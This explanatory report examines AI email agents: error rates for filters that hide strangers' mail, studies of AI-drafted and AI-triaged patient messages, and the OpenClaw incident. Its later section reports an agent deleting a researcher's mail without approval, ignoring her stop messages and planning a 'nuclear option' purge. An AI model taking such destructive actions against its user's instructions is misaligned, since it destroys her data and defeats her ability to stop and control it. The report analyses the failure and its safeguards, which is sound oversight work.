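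| Senders | Genuine messages a day | Share hidden | Hidden per day | Hidden in 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 85 | 0.5% | 0.425 | 106 |
| Strangers | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 125 |
| All | 90 | about 1% | 0.925 | 231 |

Strangers send less than 6% of the consultant's genuine mail but more than half of the genuine messages the agent hides. The overall error rate barely reflects this. If the agent's error rate on strangers' mail doubled to 20%, she would lose 250 of their messages a year, but the overall rate would rise only from about 1% to 1.6%. The agent could still be honestly advertised as 98% accurate. Anyone testing a mail agent should therefore ask for a separate error rate for first-time senders.

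The 106 messages from people she knows are less of a worry, because a colleague who gets no answer writes again, phones or mentions it at lunch. A stranger who received no error notice is more likely to conclude that she isn't interested and hire someone else, and she won't know that he wrote.

The agent also gets no correction when it hides a genuine enquiry. Maxims could learn by watching its user, but a user does nothing with a message she never sees. When a pitch reaches the inbox, though, she deletes it or marks it as junk, and an agent that learns from this will hide more messages like it. If it treats the lack of complaints about hidden mail as approval, it may hide more and more genuine mail while its record appears to improve.

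### Siegler stops checking his inbox

In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) describes handing his inbox over to three personal assistants: Muse, dots and Claude Duet. Each summarises the important mail every morning, and he has also built an overview of which messages need a reply and by when. At first he didn't trust the agents and kept checking the inbox himself, but a few months later he was comfortable leaving it to them.

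He finds them very good at filtering out noise and spam and at identifying what matters. They alert him to things he might have missed. One also tracks replies he needs before he can continue other work, though he never explicitly asked it to. He refuses their drafts, partly because he wants to know what anyone is telling people in his name and partly because reviewing the drafts is tedious.

Siegler's checking of the inbox alongside the agents was a sensible test. If they had been hiding strangers' mail as often as the consultant's agent does, a careful check would have found a missing message every other day. But Siegler doesn't say how thoroughly he compared the inbox with the agents' summaries, and he gives no count of missed messages. Now that he has stopped checking, he is much less likely to discover new errors. He still has some protection that most users won't, because a message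 that one agent leaves out may appear in another's summary.

Siegler's agents may well overlook fewer important messages than he did, which is a fairer test than perfection. He used to clear his inbox every day by postponing messages, and admits that he probably spent more time managing email than answering it. He also expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a common excuse, and jokingly tells people who haven't heard from him to blame the agents. The joke at least warns his readers that an agent may have filtered their message, a warning that strangers who email the consultant don't get.

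### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to keep hidden messages in a folder for the user to review. Suppose the consultant's agent hides 40 pitches from strangers each day and one genuine message every two days. At 5 seconds per message, the review takes her about three and a half minutes a day. If losing a genuine message wastes 20 minutes on average, the review saves her 10 minutes a day and is clearly worth doing. If the average loss is only 5 minutes, the review takes more time than it saves.

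Even a worthwhile review is hard to keep up. If the errors fall at random, she'll find no genuine message on about six days out of ten. After a few weeks of this, she may stop looking, or look without really reading. Missing a patient's urgent message to a clinic can do much more harm, so a clinic has a stronger reason to check regularly.

A digest makes the review quicker by listing only senders and subject lines, but it is one more email to read, and a vague subject line can still hide a genuine message. Newport could find Cora's mistakes in its daily briefing, and Cambridge's quarantine notices allow the same kind of check. The agent could shorten the list further by showing only the doubtful cases. Asking is better than staying silent when the probability is above q/b. Here q is 5 seconds and b is 20 minutes, so the consultant should see any stranger's message with more than a 1 in 240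 chance of being genuine. But the agent would have to tell 1 in 240 apart from 1 in 1,000, which requires much better calibration than the models showed in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests.

Research on software bug reports suggests how long a cautious review list can become. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), a specially trained Llama 3 missed 64% of the critical reports, mostly by rating them one level too low. Reviewing every report it rated "major" or above would catch 95% of the critical ones, but would mean reading 57% of all reports, or about 74% with the mix found in practice. Email may be easier to sort, but if it isn't, a user who wants to avoid missing important messages will end up reading most of her mail herself.

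Notices to senders don't take up the user's attention, and the sender knows whether the message is genuine and can try another route, such as the phone. In the November fault, though, the error notice was so full of acronyms that, as Heaton remarks, it looked like a glitch. An add-on also can't refuse a message as Microsoft's servers did, because it reads the mail after the server has accepted it. It would have to send a reply, which would confirm to spammers that the address is in use. Spammers also often forge the sender's address, so many notices would go to people who had never written.

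The agent could instead leave all messages from first-time contacts in the inbox. The consultant would then see 80 pitches for every genuine message she saved, and bulk senders could exploit this by using a new address each time. Leaving only the messages that seem personal wouldn't help much, since *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* found that models tended to accept phishing emails that mentioned the recipient's name, job and company. It's safer to give the agent access to her contacts and past correspondence so that it can recognise a client's new colleague, although this doesn't help senders who have no connection to her.

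A small random sample would give the agent some of the feedback it is missing. If it chose one in twenty of the strangers' messages it would otherwise hide and left them in the inbox, the consultant would see about two extra messages a day. About six of these would be genuine over a year. She would still miss most of the 125, but she could roughly estimate how many she was losing, and the agent could learn from her replies to those six.

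## Patient messages: AI sorting and drafted replies in clinics

The consultant can only estimate how much mail her agent hides, but clinics can find out far more about what AI does to their messages. Their medical record systems log when a clinician opens each message, which button she clicks and when she replies. Researchers have studied these logs since 2023, and clinicians' inboxes are now probably the best-studied professional setting for AI-drafted mail.

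Clinics also have a strong reason to try AI. American patients sent an average of 2.50 messages each through clinics' secure websites in 2025, up from 0.99 in 2020, according to records from more than 2,000 hospitals reported by the medical news site AJMC (2026). Office visits also rose by 17%, so patients weren't writing instead of coming in.

### How a patient message gets its answer

Medical assistants or care coordinators usually read a patient's message first and pass it to a doctor if it needs one, according to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). AI can flag a message as urgent when it arrives, so that somebody reads it sooner, and can also draft the reply.

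Epic, whose software holds the records of many American hospitals, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023. Many health systems have since rolled out the feature widely, as the American Society of Nephrology notes in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*.

Stanford was one of the first to try AI-drafted replies, and *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes its system. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which the software filled in with the patient's message, a few facts such as age and allergies, and the notes from the last visit. GPT-4 then wrote the draft. The software skipped messages that had an attachment, weren't in English or came from someone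 writing on the patient's behalf.

When the clinician opened the message, she saw the draft and two buttons, "start with draft" and "start blank reply". She could change anything, and nothing went out until she sent it, which amounted to an approval request for every reply. The clinic had delegated only the drafting, so studies of these systems test how well highly trained people review AI drafts.

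### Early trials at Stanford and San Diego

The Stanford trial ran for five weeks in the summer of 2023 with 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. Garcia's group compared the clinicians' work during the trial with their work in the five weeks before. The average clinician used 20% of the drafts available. In primary care, clinical pharmacists used 44%, while doctors and other senior clinicians used 15%. The paper's averages imply a lower overall share when counted by message, with clinicians starting from a draft in about 1,400 of the 9,621 replies for which they had one, or one in seven.

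The drafts saved no time. An average reply took a little under four and a half minutes both before and during the trial. But the clinicians' mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their work exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even if it takes as long. One clinician wrote that the drafts helped her put medical understanding into words for patients, which she hadn't realised she was doing.

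The average clinician used fewer than nine drafts in five weeks, though, and it's hard to see how so few could reduce the load so much. The trial had no control group, and only 73 clinicians completed the surveys both before and after. Garcia's group acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from the novelty of the tool or from clinicians knowing that researchers were watching.

At UC San Diego, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used a better design in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to get drafts either immediately or three weeks later. Another 70 doctors, who hadn't volunteered, worked without drafts throughout. With access to drafts, doctors spent 21.8% more time reading before they began a reply and wrote replies that were 17.9% longer, but there was no clear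 effect on the time they spent writing. The extra reading was only about five seconds per message, which is plausible for someone who now has two texts to look at.

In one example from San Diego, a doctor's review of an AI draft worked as intended. A patient wrote that their knee had improved but their elbow hurt. The draft suggested a possible X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept only its opening sentence about the knee, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been an injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

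Other comments were less reassuring. One doctor used the drafts most when covering for colleagues, because she didn't know those patients as well and could send less personal replies. She was also less likely to notice if a draft got something about those patients wrong. Another worried that she might miss inaccuracies when she was busy.

Replies at San Diego also included, by default, a standard line telling the patient that software had generated part of the message and that the doctor had "reviewed and edited" it. Tai-Seale and colleagues describe this as a matter of transparency. But a doctor who sent a draft unchanged without deleting the line would have told the patient that the draft had been edited.

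### Drafts that miss the urgency

In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) looked at what could happen if a draft went out unedited. GPT-4 wrote 100 messages from imaginary cancer patients, an oncologist corrected them for realism, and GPT-4 then drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 messages on their own, then edited the drafts for the same messages. They also rated the drafts, giving 156 ratings in all because more than half of the messages went to two doctors.

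In 11 of these ratings (7.1%), the doctor thought the unedited draft risked severe harm, and in one (0.6%) that it risked death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to make the urgency clear to the patient. Mistakes about medical facts were less of a problem. Medical exams mostly test facts, so a model can do well on them and still write a dangerous reply.

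The drafts changed little in editing. They averaged 169 words before editing and 160 after, while the doctors' own replies averaged 34. The edited replies were also similar in content to the drafts, which contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies and were less likely to tell the patient to come in.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement between doctors with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.10 when doctors wrote their own replies and 0.52 when they edited drafts. More consistent advice could be good for patients, but the doctors may have agreed more because they adopted the model's judgement when they were supposed to be checking it. In 77% of the ratings, they felt that the draft had made them more efficient.

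### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

The most direct test of human review is an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, edit the drafts as needed and "send" them to fictitious patients. The doctors came from 13 clinics of one hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the 18 drafts contained a serious error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes each one:

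- One draft got the name of a medicine wrong through a typing error.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One offered general advice about stomach viruses when the child in question had the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. The average doctor missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

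These figures also mean that, for each error, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the error in. They may have improved the tone or cut a sentence. A hospital that treats logged edits as proof of careful review would count these reviews as careful.

Even so, the doctors liked the drafts. Nineteen found them helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 thought they were safe to use. A hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the system worked well.

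Biro's group suspects automation bias, among other causes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines this as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. In the clearest experiment it covers, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, the drop was smaller but still large, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

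Good drafts may make the problem worse. Fourteen of the 18 drafts in Biro's experiment had no serious error, and a doctor who has just approved several sound replies has less reason to read the next one closely. A plausible draft also gives the doctor an explanation before she has formed her own. If she reads that a vomiting child probably has a stomach virus, the explanation fits the symptom, and she may not consider other causes.

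Suppose that one in 50 of the drafts doctors start from contains a serious error. If doctors miss two thirds of these errors, for every 1,000 such drafts they stop about seven faulty replies and send about 13. That is better than no review, but a clinic would be badly mistaken to assume that doctors catch every error. The miss rate also affects the rule for when an agent should ask for approval. If the user in the earlier client example approved two out of three bad replies, asking her would be worthwhile only when the agent was between about 98.9% and 99.3% likely to be right.

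### How far the experiment can be trusted

The percentages are rough because they come from only 20 doctors. If 13 out of 20 miss an error, the true share among similar doctors could plausibly be from 43% to 82%, and even 43% would be worrying when the error involves a blood clot.

A bigger weakness is that every doctor worked from drafts. Some might have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft too, so the experiment can't show how many errors the drafts caused. The researchers also chose the four errors, so the results don't indicate how often real drafts are wrong.

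Doctors in real clinics often know their patients, can look things up in the record and have a real person's health to worry about, which should make them more careful than in the simulation. But they are also tired and interrupted, and serious errors are probably much rarer than the experiment's four in 18, which should make them less careful. The Stanford trial found no sign of harm to patients, but it lasted only five weeks and clinicians used few drafts.

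Human review works much better in some other tasks. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking notes of an appointment can compare them with what she remembers, but to check a reply to a patient, she first has to work out the right answer. The draft saves her effort by letting her skip that step.

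The same review points out that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. This could explain why so many doctors missed the blood clot and the ketoacidosis. At least 13 doctors also missed the wrong medicine name, which this can't explain because the name was on the screen.

### Flagging urgent messages

Reliably flagging urgent messages would protect patients from some of the worst drafting errors. The accuracy of a flagging system depends on its sensitivity, the share of urgent messages it catches, and its specificity, the share of harmless messages it leaves alone rather than raising a false alarm.

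Flagging more messages is an easy way to raise sensitivity, but it usually produces more false alarms. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) argues that underrating an urgent message is typically worse than overrating a harmless one, so tests should count missed emergencies separately from other errors.

Basu and colleagues used 2,000 real messages from patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Three doctors labelled each message without seeing any AI output and judged that 165 (8.2%) described a hazard, such as a mental health crisis or a child's overdose. The researchers then tested 13 systems, including three language models told to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. They also tested hundreds of combinations.

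| System | Urgent messages caught | Messages flagged per 1,000 | Urgent messages missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 7 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.7% | 143 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 153 | 56 |
| Statistical model that weighs words | 85.5% | 729 | 12 |
| Flagged by at least two of 13 systems | 93.9% | 878 | 5 |

None of the systems Basu's group tried met its standard for working without a clinician, which was a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 80%. The group based this standard on an eye-screening system that American regulators had authorised to make diagnoses on its own.

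The statistical model caught 85.5% of the urgent messages by flagging 729 of every 1,000, which is only a modest improvement on the 73% or so that picking the same number at random would catch. The combination in the last row sends clinicians 88% of all messages, so they have almost as much to read as before. GPT-5.5 chose its messages better, catching 32% of the urgent ones while flagging only 15% of the total, but it flagged far too few. The language models in this test gave a plain yes or no, so the researchers couldn't lower a threshold to make them flag more messages, as they could with the statistical model.

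The same language models did much better on 41 scenarios written by doctors, where Claude caught 81.5% of the hazards and GPT-5.5 caught 85.2%. When the researchers gave each model eight similar messages with the correct labels, both caught every hazard in these scenarios. But on the real messages, adding examples lowered sensitivity to 21.8% for Claude and 26.1% for GPT-5.5.

Real patients used simpler and more colloquial language than the doctors who wrote the scenarios, and Basu's group thinks this explains much of the gap. The doctors' set had only 27 hazards, but the difference is far too large to be explained by the small sample. A clinic considering such a system should test it on its own patients' messages, because scenarios written by staff could give a very misleading result.

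Some features of the study may make AI look worse than it would be in practice. Each system saw one message at a time and couldn't ask the patient questions, which a nurse on the phone would do. The patients were also unusual in averaging four emergency department visits a year. A less ill group might write clearer messages about simpler problems.

How a missed flag affects the patient depends on how the clinic handles unflagged messages. If staff still read everything and the flags only move some messages to the front, an urgent message without a flag waits slightly longer. With GPT-5.5, about 126 harmless messages in every 1,000 would go ahead of it. But if the clinic leaves unflagged messages until the next day, or lets AI answer them, patients in the 56 missed cases per 1,000 are in real danger. Basu and colleagues therefore recommend using AI in addition to the staff who read messages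 first. Staff may still come to treat an unflagged message as safe, just as doctors came to trust the drafts.

### Larger studies and newer models

Later studies of drafting have more data but similar results. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York used 19.4% of their drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Better prompts raised the share from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received one, so clinicians had many drafts to ignore. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which the effort of reviewing drafts may cancel out.

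The largest study covers 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical centre, which introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024. Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, reports that patients waited 8.6% longer for a reply after the tool arrived. But when a clinician used a draft, the wait was 29.5% shorter.

Neither number isolates the tool's effect. Clinicians choose when to use a draft, probably for simple questions they would have answered quickly anyway, so 29.5% is likely too high. The longer waits overall may have had other causes, such as a growing number of messages. Yesil blames the extra work of supervising the software, which is possible, but an observational study of one hospital can't establish that.

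The tool had no clear effect on the overall share of replies that Columbia's clinicians sent outside working hours, but drafts seemed to change which messages they answered then. Using a draft made an after-hours reply 3.67 percentage points less likely for daytime messages about test results, but 4.52 points more likely for messages that arrived outside working hours, perhaps because drafts made it easier to answer from home. These results changed somewhat with the definition of working hours.

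*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, measured how far AI replies differed from what doctors would write. Citing the study, Shryock (2026) reported in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that drafts often create more editing work than they save. The researchers hadn't yet measured how long doctors took to edit the drafts (Patient Care Online, 2026), so this claim goes further than the evidence. The study also warns that clinicians might edit too little and send poor drafts to patients.

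*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took doctors the longest to fix per message, but scheduling edits took more time in total because they were so common. Connecting the model to the clinic's calendar might therefore save more time than improving its medical knowledge.

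Many clinicians value AI-drafted replies even when the drafts don't save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In trials in working clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all who did edited them, and time savings were inconsistent, but many still felt less burdened. Evaluators often rated AI replies at least as clear and informative as clinicians' replies, and sometimes more empathetic. A San Diego doctor who liked the empathic tone said it made her feel better about sending the message. Others found the drafts wordy or robotic.

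Newer systems write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 cancer patients' messages. They preferred drafts from two hospital-managed systems to those from Epic's tool and expected the preferred drafts to need less editing. The gap was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. The raters still had occasional concerns about the medical advice.

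None of these newer studies repeats Biro's test of whether doctors catch errors, so there is little reason to think that review has become more reliable. Better drafts could still make patients safer. If a new model cut serious errors from four per 100 drafts to one, but doctors trusted it more and missed 90% of errors instead of two thirds, they would send about 0.9 faulty replies per 100 drafts, down from 2.7.

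As for urgent messages, Basu's group tested recent models on real patient messages in 2026, and the models missed most of the hazards. Later models may do better, but a high score on scenarios written by doctors wouldn't be good evidence that they do.

Clinics can change how they use drafts without waiting for better models. They can have the agent withhold its draft and send the message straight to a nurse or doctor whenever the message might describe an emergency, as it should have done for the child who had ketoacidosis. This safeguard depends on detecting emergencies reliably, and the language models in Basu's test caught less than a third of them.

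A clinic could also have the doctor write first. She would read the message, write a line such as "could be a clot, needs to be seen today", and let the model turn it into a clear and kind reply. She would have to form her own judgement before seeing any text from the model, but would still get help with the wording, which the Stanford clinician valued. If the model left out "today", she could check the reply against her own note.

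## The OpenClaw agent that began deleting a researcher's mail

In the clinics, software wrote drafts, but a clinician had to send them. In February 2026, Summer Yue thought she had set a similar limit for her own mail agent. Yue directs work at Meta's superintelligence lab on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. She told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but it began deleting mail anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone.

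The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that connects a language model to a user's accounts and computer. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as software that runs on the user's machine and acts without waiting for a prompt. Users give it orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Willison (2026) reports that its first code dates from 25 November 2025 and that within three months it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which work like public bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub.

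OpenClaw gives the model far more freedom than a mail add-on that can only label and archive messages. The model can write the commands a programmer would type into a terminal, and the harness runs them. According to a warning in OpenClaw's introductory file, tools run directly on the user's computer unless she sets up a sandbox, a sealed-off area for the agent to work in.

### What happened that evening

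Yue had used OpenClaw for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, a small one with less important mail. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was archiving old email from some accounts when she asked it to check her personal inbox too. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

Willison (2026) describes a screenshot Yue posted of what followed. At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. One included a comment about a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Another comment was an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone.

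Yue ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer that hosted the agent, and ended all of its processes. When she confronted the agent afterwards, it replied that it had violated her instruction and that she was right to be upset.

Yue posted about the incident on 23 February, which databases list as the date of the incident itself. Willison (2026) reproduced the post in *Quoting Summer Yue* at 13:01 UTC that day, which was early morning in the United States. If Yue was there, the agent started deleting her mail no later than the evening of Sunday 22 February.

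### How much mail did it delete?

Accounts of the damage range from an attempted deletion to the loss of the whole inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. TechBriefly puts the number at more than 200. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says "hundreds", as does OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a summary written by AI. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says that thousands of messages vanished and that the agent nearly erased all her correspondence. Gizmodo reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

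The agent almost certainly deleted some of Yue's mail. She wrote of watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" and told it afterwards that it had been "deleting my emails without my approval", but she gave no number in either statement. It is implausible that the agent deleted the entire inbox, because she interrupted it and its plan excluded the past week's mail and the keep list. The best guess seems to be hundreds of messages, though that figure may come from the agent's description of what it had done, which would be weaker evidence than a count of the messages in the trash.

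If the commands did what the comment described, Yue had 30 days to restore those messages, because Gmail keeps trashed mail that long before erasing it.

All of this depends on Yue's posts and screenshots. PoweredbyAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), a repost of TechCrunch's article, notes that TechCrunch couldn't verify what happened to the inbox and that Yue didn't answer its request for comment. But she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her, and OpenClaw's code fits her account of the stop messages.

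### How an instruction can disappear

Yue blamed compaction, the step in which an agent's software condenses a long session to make room for more. The emails the agent reads go into the same running record as the user's instructions. When that record nears the limit of the context window, the software replaces the older part with a summary and keeps the most recent messages word for word, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026), the documentation in force that month.

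Suppose, using invented numbers, that the context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes 500. A toy inbox of 100 emails fills a quarter of the window, so compaction never happens. A real inbox fills the window after about 400 emails. Yue's instruction was nineteen words long, or about 25 tokens, and came before all of the mail, so it was in the part that the software condenses first. If a 2,000-token summary divided its space in proportion to length, the instruction would get a quarter of a token. It survives only if the model that writes the summary gives more weight to these nineteen words than to the newsletters after them.

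Users set limits at the start of a job, before most of the material comes in, so the limits are nearly always among the oldest text. Yue also had little chance of noticing the compaction, because in February OpenClaw announced one in the chat only if the user had switched on its more detailed "verbose" mode.

Her diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. Losing the words "don't action until I tell you to" explains why the agent stopped waiting, but not why it deleted anything, because the same sentence asked only for suggestions. TechCrunch thought the agent might have fallen back on its instructions for the toy inbox. The agent was also archiving old mail elsewhere when Yue added the new inbox, and a summary such as "clear old mail from all the user's accounts" would explain everything in the screenshot. Windows Central reports that Yue had earlier removed every line she could find in the agent's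 instruction files that told it to be proactive, and that she wondered whether she had missed one.

OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session, including summaries, on the user's computer. The transcript on Yue's Mac mini should show what the summary left out.

### Rules in the text and rules in the software

Yue's instruction was only text in the model's context. It worked only while it stayed there and had enough influence on the model's output, and nothing else in the system checked whether she had approved a deletion. A rule that the harness enforces, such as a required approval request, still applies when the instruction is no longer in the context.

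OpenClaw already had such a mechanism, described in its *Exec approvals* (2026) documentation, dated 21 February. With this setting on, the software on the user's computer shows her every command before running it. She can allow it once, allow it always or refuse it, and if she doesn't decide in time, the command doesn't run. She can also have the requests sent to a chat app and answer them there. If Yue had turned on the setting and had requests sent to her phone, the first deletion would have waited for her approval there.

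Enforced approval evidently wasn't on, or didn't cover these commands. According to OpenClaw's documentation as of April, the agent ran commands without approval by default, and users had to tighten the settings if they wanted to be asked first. If the default was the same in February, new users had no enforced approval until they turned it on.

Even a user who had switched approvals on could have lost mail by clicking "always allow". In the February version, this button added a program to a list of trusted programs. The screenshot shows the agent searching Gmail with a command-line program, which presumably also moved messages to the trash. If so, a user who clicked "always allow" for a harmless search would have approved the deletions too. The June version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a way to trust a program only with particular arguments, so a user could allow searches and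 still be asked about deletions.

If the agent asks for approval of every command, the user has to read code, and approving a single loop can empty an inbox. If the agent instead asks about each batch of 20 messages, clearing 10,000 takes 500 approvals, and few people would read the last ones carefully. A better request would list the messages and let the user approve the list.

A simpler option, and the most reliable one for Yue's purpose, was to let the agent read mail but not change it, which Gmail's permissions allow. The agent could still have suggested deletions, but even a bad summary would not have enabled it to carry them out.

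After the incident, the agent wrote a new "hard rule" into its memory file, which was to show the plan, get approval, and then act. 3DTested's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, a copy of the Tom's Hardware article, points out that text in this file effectively survives compaction, which makes it a real improvement on a chat message. But the file is still only text for the model to read, and the new rule depends on obedience from the same model that broke the earlier one.

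### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't stop it

Compaction can't explain why the agent kept going after Yue's messages from the phone, because those messages were minutes old and the software keeps recent text intact.

OpenClaw did have a stop command that bypassed the model. The harness ended the run if a user sent "/stop" or one of six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt) with nothing else in the message. The old code, visible in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, compared the whole message with the list and ignored only capitalization and surrounding spaces. "Stop" would have worked, but "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match, and even "Stop!" would have failed. Commenters correctly told Yue afterwards that a plain "stop" was built in, but most people would not guess that while their mail was being deleted.

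A message that did not match the list was treated as ordinary text for the model. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, as it stood in September, explains that a message sent during a run normally joins it at the model's next step. Under another setting, it waits until the run is over. The model may therefore have received Yue's orders and carried on, or the software may have held them back. If the agent had started a loop, the orders may also have gone unread until the loop ended, because the model takes no steps while a single command works through thousands of emails.

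Killing the processes at the computer worked because it didn't require the agent to read anything. Yue might also have stopped the deletions from her phone by revoking the agent's access to her Google account, though few users would have thought of that within three minutes. The mail server would then have rejected the agent's commands.

OpenClaw's developers changed the stop command almost at once. According to the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026), it now accepts more phrases, stop words in several other languages, and punctuation at the end. The Openclaw Newsletter was describing the release by 25 February. The change doesn't mention Yue, but the new phrases include "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and the notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example. The first draft of the change still treated "do not do that" as ordinary text, but the released version added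 it as a stop phrase, so all three of her orders would now end a run.

This does more for her case than for the general problem, because the software still requires an exact match, and "stop deleting my mail" isn't among the phrases in the September documentation. The developers could make the agent stop whenever it receives a message containing "stop" during a run. That would sometimes interrupt it unnecessarily, for instance when a user writes "stop labelling receipts as urgent". But an unnecessary stop wastes perhaps half a minute, while an agent that misses a request to stop can delete hundreds of emails, so a mail agent should need much less evidence to stop than to delete. Programs running in the background are another weak point, because the September page tells users to ask the agent to end them, so stopping them depends on the model again.

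Compaction changed more slowly. An update of 27 February, described in OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026), made summaries preserve identifiers such as reference codes, but it did not specifically protect a user's prohibitions. By April, according to that month's version of the page, the software reminded the agent to save important notes before each compaction and could notify the user when one began, though the notice was off by default. The page's claim that the reminder "prevents context loss" is too strong, since the model still has to judge which notes are important.

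### Why the toy inbox was misleading

Yue wrote that she had become overconfident because the workflow had been working on her toy inbox for weeks. "Real inboxes hit different", she added. Those weeks were decent evidence that the agent made sensible suggestions and waited when her instruction was in its context. But the small inbox probably never triggered compaction, so even another year of success on it would have given almost no evidence about what the agent would do afterward.

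Counting correct results to rule out rare errors helps only if the test messages resemble the later ones. Yue changed both the size of the inbox and the importance of the mail on the same day, and the change in size was enough to make the software behave in a way she had never seen.

She could easily have tested for this on the toy inbox by giving the agent the instruction, typing "/compact", which forces a compaction in OpenClaw, and checking whether the agent still waited. If it didn't, that would have been enough reason to keep it away from her real mail, though a single success wouldn't prove much, since the next summary might be worse.

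### Whose mistake was it?

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", and many commenters agreed. They had a point, because she gave an agent the power to delete mail she cared about and relied on a chat message to restrain it, when the software offered a way to enforce the limit.

But the case that the product was defective is stronger. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the first words on OpenClaw's website as "Clears your inbox". Someone who uses a product for its first advertised purpose, and tells it in plain English to wait, should be able to expect it to wait or at least warn her that it may lose the instruction. The stop command was a worse defect, because a safety control has to work for a frightened person who hasn't read the manual. OpenClaw was three months old and free, which excuses some faults but makes it odd to advertise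 it for real inboxes.

TechCrunch concluded more broadly that agents for office workers were still risky and might be ready for widespread use by 2027 or 2028. A single incident can't support much of that. Nobody knows how many people had let OpenClaw clean their inboxes without trouble, and people rarely post about cleanups that go well. The incident is better evidence about a particular design, in which the model can delete mail and the only safeguard is a written instruction not to. No attacker was involved, unlike in the tests that researchers have run with OpenClaw and hostile mail.

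Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, discussed the case at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in early March. She asked how anyone could be sure that these systems were rigorously tested and safe to delegate to if Meta's head of AI safety had such trouble. She repeated the claim that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but her question doesn't depend on it. She also warned of "accountability laundering", in which companies avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm.

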